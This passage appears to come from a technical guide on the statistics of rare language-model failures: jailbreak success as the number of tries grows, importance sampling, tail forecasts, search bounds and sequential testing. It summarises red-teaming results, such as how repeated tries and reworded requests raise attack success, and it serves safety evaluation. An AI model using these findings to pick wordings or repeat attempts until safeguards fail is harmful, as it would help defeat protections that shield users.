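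The test used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges. The average error at 1,000 tries was 1.66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the published results for the 12 combinations. A simpler method, which puts each request's measured failure rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, was off by 12.04 points. It gives any request with no failures in 100 tries a zero chance of ever failing. But a request with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 tries and a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000.

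The average error of 1.66 points makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because in six of the 12 combinations more than 97% of the requests had failed by 1,000 tries, which leaves little room for error. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points, still far better than the simpler method's 17.3. The worst prediction was that 82.5% of requests would have failed, when 88.6% had. Nine of the 12 predictions underestimated the share of requests that failed, making the language models look safer than they were.

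These tests also had far more failures than a study of rare failures would. A study with a 1% failure rate would have to estimate α from only a few requests, so we shouldn't expect an error as small as two points.

The formula can also be used to estimate how many tries it takes to reach a given per-request rate. From 200 responses per request, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted that three attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 tries to reach 95%. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Such estimates are much less reliable when α is small. Halving the share of requests that have not failed takes 2^(1/α) times as many tries, which is about 10 times for α = 0.3 but 1,024 times for α = 0.1. One passage in the paper wrongly associates a small α with fast-growing risk.

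### When the beta distribution is wrong

Under the beta model, every request eventually fails. In practice, a filter might block some requests every time. If a fraction π of requests can never fail and the rest follow the beta model, Feng, Liu and colleagues show that the per-request rate becomes

(1 − π) × [1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × *N*^(−α)]

and levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%.

Ignoring the possibility that some requests never fail can make the prediction much too high. Suppose half of the requests never fail and the other half fail 5% of the time. After 100 tries, the per-request rate is almost exactly 50% and stays there. A beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 11.7 matches both the average failure rate of 2.5% and the per-request rate after 100 tries, but it predicts a per-request rate of about 75% after 1,000 tries. In this example, the failure counts would reveal the problem, because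 most of the vulnerable requests would have around five failures each, while the beta model predicts many with only one or two, but real data are rarely so clear. A judge with any false alarms can also hide the levelling-off, since it will eventually flag a response even to a request that never fails.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the beta model underestimates how many requests will produce a failure after many tries. In Biroli's model, the failure rates are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution, and the exponent grows with *N* instead of staying at α. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent is about 0.5 at 100 tries and 1.5 at 10,000. Extrapolating from 100 tries with a fixed exponent of 0.5 would leave 3.7% of requests without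 a failure after 10,000 tries, whereas the log-normal model leaves about 0.4%.

Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on up to 100 tries, but only for small open models. It would also explain why most of Feng, Liu and colleagues' predictions were too low, although 12 related results are weak evidence. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another shape, a power law that turns into an exponential. Biroli attributes this change to the limited number of requests in the data. Once only the most resistant request is left, the remaining share falls exponentially, as it does for any single request.

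These statistical models differ mainly in how they treat requests that have not failed yet, so a good fit to the first 100 tries is little help in choosing between them. Researchers who extrapolate can publish several models' predictions and check them by running the full number of tries on a random subset of requests.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. A comparison of the underlying quantities must be able to support the claim, which they call conceptual coherence. Each measured rate must also measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. Using the same judge doesn't guarantee measurement validity, because the judge's error rates may differ between models or contexts.

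Per-request rates based on different numbers of tries don't meet the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison that used the best of 392 responses per request for one attack and a single response per request for another. The first attack seemed much better, with a success rate of 89% against 31%. A request that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 tries. The same mistake could easily occur in the invented study. If every request failed 1% of the time in both contexts, and the researchers sampled one response in chat but ten in the tool session, the per-request rates would be 1% and 9.6%.

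Even with equal numbers of tries, the per-request rate can rise without the average response becoming more dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues had two Llama 2 models answer 100 harmful requests 49 times under each of 49 sampling settings. The per-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the per-request rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests failed less often, while others went from almost never failing to failing occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the per-response rate, but the occasional failures meant that more requests failed at least once.

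The reported success rate also depends on how researchers combine results from different wordings. Suppose one wording works on half of the requests and another on the other half. Counting a request as a success if either wording works gives 100%, while reporting the rate for the best single wording gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the name "Top-1" for both measures.

#### Rankings that reverse

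The ranking of two models can also reverse as *N* grows. Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every request, while model B always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest. With one try per request, A's failure rate is 1% and B's is 5%. From the sixth try on, A is more likely to have failed at least once, and after 100 tries that probability is 63% for A and still 5% for B. B will therefore produce more harmful answers if everyone asks once, but A is worse against users who keep trying.

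The ranking of real models and attacks can change with the number of tries. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after 1,000 responses per request. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate on a single try had succeeded on more requests by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the other on 75%.

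In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of the model Vicuna, the ranking of two attacks reversed when both had the same limit on responses per request. The first attack had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while the second had 32% with only one. When both could use up to five, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The new limit also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

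The most useful *N* for a ranking depends on how many tries users have. If a developer suspends accounts after ten harmful requests, the rate at ten tries describes the risk from one account, but someone with a hundred accounts has a thousand tries.

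## Estimating rates too small to count directly

If a model fails once in a million responses, researchers must sample about 3 million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. To measure the rate to within about 10%, they need about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million responses.

Researchers can study such failures with far fewer samples by using other methods, but each method needs an assumption that direct sampling doesn't. Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Tail extrapolation uses the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set will be. Guided search looks for harmful responses and adds up their exact probabilities.

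### Importance sampling

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives response *x* to a particular request, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is the total probability of all the failures:

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

Now let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the altered model gives the same response. Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged, provided that the altered model can produce every failure the original can:

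*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average of [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over responses from the altered model. Researchers can therefore sample *n* responses from that model and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *h*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

A failure that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated studies equals the true rate. To calculate the weights, researchers need the probability of every token in the response under both models.

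Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the altered model fails 10% of the time, and every failure has the same weight. That weight must be 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If 104 of 1,000 responses are failures, the estimate is 104 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0104%. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the true rate, depends only on how much the number of failures varies:

| Method, with 1,000 samples | Expected failures | Relative error |
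|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.1 | √(0.9999/0.1) = 316% |
| Importance sampling, equal weights | 100 | √(0.9/100) = 9.5% |

Direct sampling would find no failures 90% of the time. It would need about 1.1 million samples to match the precision of importance sampling here.

The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model's failures. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single sample would give *p* exactly. But building this model would require already knowing *p*, so researchers have to approximate the model.

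#### How uneven weights spoil the estimate

Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure. It produces kind A once in 100,000 responses and kind B nine times in 100,000, for the same total of 1 in 10,000. The altered model still fails 10% of the time, but 99% of its failures are kind A. Kind A then has a weight of about 0.0001 and kind B a weight of 0.09.

In 1,000 samples, researchers would see about 99 failures of kind A and, on average, one of kind B. They would see none of kind B 37% of the time. In that case the estimate would be about 0.001%, ten times too low, but it would look precise because it is based on about 99 equally weighted failures. If they saw two of kind B, the estimate would be almost twice the true rate. The actual relative error is 90%, not the 9.5% in the table.

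A standard check is the effective sample size of the failures:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective number of failures equals the actual number if all the weights are the same, and it is close to 1 if a single failure dominates. With 99 failures of kind A and one of kind B, it is only 1.2, which is a clear warning that one failure dominates the estimate. With 99 failures of kind A and none of kind B, it is 99 and gives no warning, because the check can only detect uneven weights that appear in the sample.

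If the altered model never produces kind B, the estimate settles at a tenth of the true rate, however many samples researchers take. They can repeat the analysis with a differently altered model, which might fail in other ways. They can also compare the estimates with direct sampling for requests whose failures are common enough to count. Neither check can prove that the altered model can produce every kind of failure.

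Long responses make the weights more uneven because the ratio *P*/*Q* is a product over all the tokens. If each token independently raises the average squared weight by just 1%, a 500-token response raises it 145-fold, and 1,000 samples are only about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. This could be a serious problem in tool sessions, which can be very long. Angell and colleagues give a formula for several turns, which multiplies the ratios from every turn, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason first.

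#### How well it works in practice

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from importance sampling with the 10,000 direct responses they had collected for each harmful request. Altering a model more strongly made failures more common but also made the weights more uneven, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose a version that balanced the two. The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using 500 to 1,000 samples per request, 10 to 20 times fewer. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000.

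The saving is smaller than in the toy case, but it is only the ratio of the sample sizes compared, so the method's true advantage could be larger or smaller. The comparison is weak at the lowest rates, where one failure in 10,000 direct responses to a request gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The published comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, although researchers most need another method for those requests.

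Rewritten requests provide better evidence. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target, and the estimated failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For each of 100 requests, they then took the rewrite with the highest estimate and sampled it directly 100 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewrites, compared with 11% of the original requests, so the estimates had correctly identified more dangerous wordings. The variation between rewrites also means that a precise rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rates for other wordings of the same request.

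*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for Angell and colleagues' method. For one group of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method gave an average failure rate of 0.57%, compared with 0.25% from 10,000 direct samples. The effective sample size was 1.0, so nearly all of the estimate in each run came from a single response. But the altered model was probably a poor choice for these requests, because it failed only 0.39% of the time, barely more than the original.

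In another test, a very small model wrote stories, and the failure was a toxic story, with a true rate of about 1 in 80,000. Importance sampling found toxic stories in 89% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same number of samples would have found any in only about 16%. But the importance sampling estimates varied widely between runs, despite a seemingly excellent average effective sample size of 747. Their standard deviation was three times the true rate, slightly worse than direct sampling would have achieved. The example with two kinds of failure had the same problem, in which most runs look fine and a few contain a sample with an enormous weight.

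#### Copying promising responses instead of altering the model

Liu and colleagues propose a method that samples only from the original model. The software starts many responses in parallel, pauses them at set points, and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies some responses from the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the others, adjusting the individual weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if 2 of 100 unfinished responses look risky, the software could replace them with 50 copies that share a total weight of 0.02, and keep 50 of the other 98 with a total weight of 0.98. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished responses that failed.

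If the software groups the responses badly, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased. In the story test, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. The best version used the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) early in a response and a toxicity score later. It needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision.

Its average estimate was within 4% of the reference rate, but that agreement is partly luck. The reference rate came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

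A clearer advantage of the new method is that researchers can reuse the samples if they change the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, the true rate in one test rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Reweighting the old importance samples gave an estimate of 12.1 in 100,000, which is 58% too low, because the altered model had mostly generated highly toxic stories. Four versions of the new method were off by 1% to 14%. The same problem could arise in the invented study if the researchers first counted only full compliance and later included partial help.

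### Rare inputs instead of rare responses

Importance sampling can also search for unusual inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem earlier in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it low-probability estimation. They asked how often a model's next token would be one particular rare token when inputs were drawn at random from a given distribution. Their models always chose the most probable token, so the only randomness came from the input.

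Wu and Hilton tested three very small models on eight kinds of input, such as random English words or fragments of code. The target tokens had true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once. To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Even then, a token with a rate of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times.

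Importance sampling worked best overall. It generated inputs that made the target token more likely and reweighted them, but it could fail completely if it found no input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton's main alternative avoids this search. It splits the model's internal activations for each input into two parts, which it assumes are independent, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than direct sampling.

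Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the method of recombining activations tended to overestimate. They propose multilevel splitting, which treats a rare event as a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the software keeps the examples closest to the target and makes varied copies of them for the next step. Parulekar and Liu apply this to the model's activations, so the result depends on how well they have modelled the usual distribution of those activations.

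Splitting usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but recombining activations could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it mostly overestimated. That may suit an audit for catastrophic failures, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But these experiments covered only single-token outputs from tiny models, and it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for full responses from a modern chatbot.

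### Forecasting the riskiest request

A developer may care less about the failure rate for one request than about the most dangerous request that users will send. If a test has 1,000 requests and users will send 100,000, the worst one is probably not in the test. The Gumbel-tail forecast of Jones and colleagues extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the failure probability *p* of each of the *m* test requests.
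2. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which increases with *p*.
3. Rank the scores. About *i*/(*m* + 1) of all requests should score at least as high as the *i*-th highest.
4. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of requests that score at least *ψ*.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* requests, set *S* = 1/*n*. The line gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and the forecast probability is *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

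As a simplified example with a line through just two points, suppose one test request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. These probabilities have scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests adds 0.29 to the score.

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
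| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the second measured probability were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 5.9%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many values approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line in step 4. Jones and colleagues expect this distribution by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

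#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 requests intended to get the answer. They used a test set of 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest failure probability among another 10,000 to 90,000. The comparison method, a log-normal forecast, fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary requests strongly influenced its forecast for the few risky ones.

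| Result for the riskiest request | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within an order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Larger test sets reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 requests.

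In most of these experiments, "failure" meant producing one fixed harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate the probability of a given sentence without sampling. A model can phrase the same information in many other ways, so the real failure probabilities were probably higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a relevant keyword. When no test request had a failure probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. Importance sampling could estimate such probabilities with less computation for models whose weights are available.

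#### When the test is missing a kind of request

The forecast assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if users learn from each refusal or if the product attracts new kinds of users. Jones and colleagues also forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion would span six.

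Even if test requests come from the same distribution as users' requests, a small test can miss a rare but dangerous kind of request. If one request in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, but a million requests from users would include about 100. A line fitted to a test with none would describe only the ordinary requests. In the invented study, the ten highest probabilities could all come from one family, and the forecast would then mostly reflect that family.

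*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. A response counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. Jones and colleagues generated all their requests for each question by giving one model a single set of instructions, so those requests were probably much more alike than real prompts.

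Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into random noise, curvature in what should be a straight line, and error from kinds of request missing from the sample. With ten points, the noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why most of Jones and colleagues' errors were overestimates. Missing kinds of request make it too low. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast, which could help a developer but not an outside tester.

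Angell and colleagues estimate the risk without fitting a line. If a share *F* of test requests have a failure probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*^*n*. Their predictions matched a held-out set well, but they had split the rewrites of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had rewrites in both sets. The match is therefore evidence only about new wordings of those requests. This approach also can't predict a failure probability higher than any in the test.

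### Proven lower bounds from guided search

The possible responses to a request form a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Suppose a search finds one harmful path with a probability of 0.002% and another, on a different branch, with a probability of 0.0005%. The failure rate is then at least their sum, 0.0025%. This lower bound has no confidence level because it involves no random sampling.

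Nazeri and colleagues use the model's activations to guide the search towards branches likely to become harmful. If the guidance is poor, the search finds fewer failures and the bound is lower but still valid. They stop following a branch once the text is harmful and count the branch's whole probability as harmful. This assumes that harmful text stays harmful whatever comes next, which may be wrong if, for example, the model goes on to explain why a plan would not work.

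With a budget of 1,000 tokens per test, direct sampling found no harmful responses to any of four requests. The guided search usually found some, giving lower bounds on the probability of a harmful response from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The highest bound, about 1 in 750,000, would matter in a product that receives a million such requests a day. The lowest proves that a failure is possible but has no practical importance.

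These bounds are not a good way to rank models or settings. For one request, the bound was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at a temperature of 0.4 and only 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ at a temperature of 1.0, but the search may have found less of the harmful probability at the higher temperature. The model sampled each token from its 10 or 20 most probable tokens, so the bounds apply only to a product that samples in the same way. For three of the requests, a response counted as harmful if it contained certain keywords, even if the rest of it was useless.

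#### Why a lower bound can't show safety

If a search gives a lower bound of one in a billion, the true failure rate could still be 10%, because the search may have missed most of the failures. A search that finds no failures gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of every model. To show that a model is safe, researchers need an upper bound on its failure rate, so they have to account for the branches they haven't explored.

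Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a search that calculates both bounds. It explores the most probable branches first and judges only complete responses, so it doesn't have to assume that harmful text stays harmful. In terms of failures, the bounds are

lower bound = probability of the harmful responses found

upper bound = 1 − probability of the safe responses found

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the failure rate is the total probability of the responses the search has not yet found. If the search has found safe responses with a total probability of 70% and harmful ones with 0.001%, the failure rate is between 0.001% and 30%. To prove that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the search would have to find safe responses with a total probability of more than 99.99%.

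This may be possible for short, predictable answers, but not for most chatbot replies. If the most probable token has a probability of 95% at each of 100 steps, the most likely response has a probability of 0.6%, and the rest is spread over an enormous number of others. Wadhwa and colleagues' main result is also about showing danger: their search proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random samples did, with fewer runs of the model.

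### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the researchers' access to the model, how rare the failure is and what they want to claim.

| Method | Access needed | Size of rate | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Ordinary use of the model | Down to about 3 divided by the number of trials | An estimate or an upper bound |
| Importance sampling | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 in published checks, possibly lower | An estimate for particular requests |
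| Weighted ensemble (copying promising responses) | Control over unfinished responses, and activations for the best results | About 1 in 100,000 in a very small model | An estimate for particular requests |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | A failure probability for each test request | Up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test | A forecast for the riskiest request from the same source |
| Guided search | Token probabilities, and activations for Nazeri and colleagues' version | Any, if the search finds a failure | Proof that the rate for one request is at least a certain value |

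Researchers who can use a model only through an ordinary chat service are limited to direct sampling and forecasts based on it. For those with access to the weights, importance sampling is worth trying first when a request produces no failures in a few thousand direct samples. Guided search is better for proving that the model can fail or for collecting examples for further safety training.

Direct sampling is the best choice for supporting a claim that the failure rate is below a certain limit, even with full access. Its upper bound of 3/*n* holds for every kind of failure the judge can recognise, including kinds nobody thought of. A low estimate from importance sampling may only mean that the altered model fails in different ways from the original. In the invented study, the researchers could use direct sampling for the overall failure rate in tool sessions and importance sampling for a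 few requests they consider especially dangerous, and report the two results separately.

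## Stopping rules, multiple contexts and excluded trials

Most of the calculations so far assume that the researchers decided how many trials to run, which contexts to test and which trials to count before they saw any results. If the results influence these choices, a model can look much more dangerous or much safer than it is.

### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose the researchers send requests until the model fails once, and then report 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials it took. If the true failure rate is 1%, the first failure comes within ten trials 9.6% of the time, and the reported rate is then at least 10%. Long runs can't balance this out, because even a run of 1,000 trials gives a rate only 0.9 percentage points too low. For a true rate *p*,

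average of 1/*n* = −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*)

which is about 4.7% when *p* is 1%. The exaggeration is worse for rarer failures. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average report is about seven times too high.

The remedy is to continue until the model has failed a fixed number of times, *k*, with *k* at least 2, and to report

estimated failure rate = (*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The last trial is always a failure, because a failure is what ends the study, so the formula leaves it out. The average estimate then equals the true rate. Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, credit the design to Haldane (1945). The simpler estimate *k*/*n* is still too high on average, but the error shrinks as *k* grows:

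| Failures before stopping | Average number of trials at a true rate of 1% | Average of *k*/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.65% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.93% |
| 3 | 300 | 1.49% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.11% |

For *k* of 3 or more, the typical error of the unbiased estimate is less than 1/√(*k* − 2) of the true rate. With ten failures, the typical error is at most about 35% of the true rate, however rare the failures are. Researchers can't choose how many trials this will take. At a failure rate of 0.1%, ten failures take 10,000 trials on average. A model that never fails would keep the test running forever, so they also need to set a maximum number of trials. If they reach it with fewer than *k* failures, the ordinary rate (failures divided by trials) is the right estimate, and the whole procedure remains unbiased.

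A team that stopped at its first failure can still report an interval. If the failure came on the 20th trial, the 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 17.6%, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting only "5%".

### Looking at the results more than once

Researchers often check their results after each batch and stop once the p-value is below 0.05. The 5% false alarm rate applies only to a single look. With five equally spaced looks at a large sample, it rises to about 14%, and *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) points out that a team that never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Confidence intervals have the same problem, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval's coverage is guaranteed only when the number of trials is fixed beforehand.

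The simplest remedy is to plan in advance how many times to check the results and divide the 5% error probability among those checks. With five planned checks, each gets 1%. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 1.52% instead of 0.99%.

Researchers who want to check the results after every trial can use an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model fails on at least 1% of trials, and the gambler expects a rate of 0.1%. The gambler starts with $1. Each safe response multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. At a true failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. If the hypothesis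 is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the researchers check. If the gambler reaches $20, they can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

| Failures seen | Trials needed to reach $20 | Trials in a fixed plan allowing that many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 299 |
| 1 | 587 | 473 |
| 2 | 842 | 628 |

The sequential test needs more trials in each row, but the researchers don't have to guess beforehand how many failures to allow. They can continue after an unlucky failure, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 trials on average. At a true rate of 0.5%, about half of all runs would never end in a pass, so this test needs a maximum length too.

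The sequential probability ratio test adds a second boundary, at which the researchers stop and declare that the model has failed. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to agents that should complete 90% of their tasks. To detect a drop to 80%, a test of fixed length needs about 109 trials. The paper reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 trials if the agent still completes 90% of its tasks and 34 if it completes only 80%. The figure of 34 is too low for the stated error rates. Wald's standard formula gives an average of about 54 in both cases, which is about half the length of the fixed test.

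Some general-purpose sequential methods need far more trials than necessary when failures are rare. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the allowed error δ among infinitely many looks, giving look *n* a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²). These shares add up to δ, so the interval is valid at every look. But the interval is designed for any score between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the small variance of a rare yes-or-no event. At 95% confidence, its upper limit on the failure rate is 16% after 300 trials with no failures, and reaching 1% would take about 139,000 such trials.

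Researchers have also built sequential tests for comparing and auditing models. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), two versions of a model answer the same stream of prompts, and a small neural network bets on how their behaviour scores differ, using only what it learned from earlier answers. The test reports a change once the winnings reach 1/α, where α is the allowed false alarm rate. The experiments covered toxicity and translation. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to audits in which testers choose each new case after seeing earlier results. It reports finding no earlier e-value method for such audits.

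### Searching many contexts for a weak spot

Suppose the researchers extend the invented study to 20 contexts, with 200 trials in each, and the true failure rate is 0.5% everywhere. They expect one failure per context. The chance of three or more in any particular context is 8.0%, so the chance that at least one context shows three or more is

1 − 0.920^20 = 81%

On average, the worst context would have 3.2 failures, a measured rate of 1.6%. Reporting that rate would make an ordinary context look three times as dangerous as it is. The estimate is too high because the researchers picked the context for its high count, which was partly due to luck. Luck also makes other contexts look too safe, and about seven of the 20 would show no failures.

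#### Correcting for the number of tests

If the researchers already know the general failure rate and test each context against it at the 5% level, four failures in a context are enough to raise an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 contexts is then 31%. Holm's method keeps this chance below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. The worst context then needs six failures to raise an alarm.

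This makes real weak spots harder to detect. If one context had a true failure rate of 3%, six times the normal rate, it would produce at least four failures 85% of the time but at least six only 56% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, rather than the chance of any false finding. That makes sense for a search whose results will be retested. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses this kind of control, with e-values, for searches in which a model proposes new tests after seeing which earlier ones failed.

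A correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the researchers made, not only those they report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a knowledge test. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Multiple testing also affects claims that a test would have found any serious problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. To keep the total risk of a miss at 5%, they allowed 0.5% for each kind. A kind must then occur in at least 0.00286% of responses for the risk of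 missing it to stay within 0.5%. If there were only one kind, with a 5% limit, the threshold would be about 0.0022%, so the correction makes little difference here. The assumption that the audit would detect every kind with at least ten examples is a much bigger risk.

#### Testing the worst context again

The best way to check a suspicious context is to run new trials in it alone and leave out the trials that made it look suspicious. Suppose the researchers run 1,000 new trials in the worst of the 20 contexts and decide beforehand that ten or more failures will confirm the problem. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, they will see that many only about 3% of the time. If it is 1.5%, they will do so about 93% of the time. The failure rate in the new trials needs no correction for having picked the worst context.

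Researchers who can't collect more data can split the data they have. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from 150 small models. To measure how badly each model did on its weakest tenth of prompts, they used half of the responses to choose those prompts and the other half to calculate the rate.

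A fresh sample removes the effect of luck, but the weakness may still be specific to one model. Chang and colleagues also compared 91 jailbreak templates. The most effective template was the same in 67% of model pairs that differed only in the order of their post-training examples, but in only 27% of pairs pre-trained on the same data from different random seeds.

Experimenters can also estimate the exaggeration and subtract it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) do this for model rankings in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of tasks, find the leader in that sample and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on all the tasks. On a programming test with 173 models, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction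 reduced the average error of the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method's proof assumes large samples, so I would not rely on it for contexts with only a few failures each.

#### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves the estimate for each context towards the average of all contexts:

pooled estimate = (*n* × context's own rate + *m* × overall rate) / (*n* + *m*)

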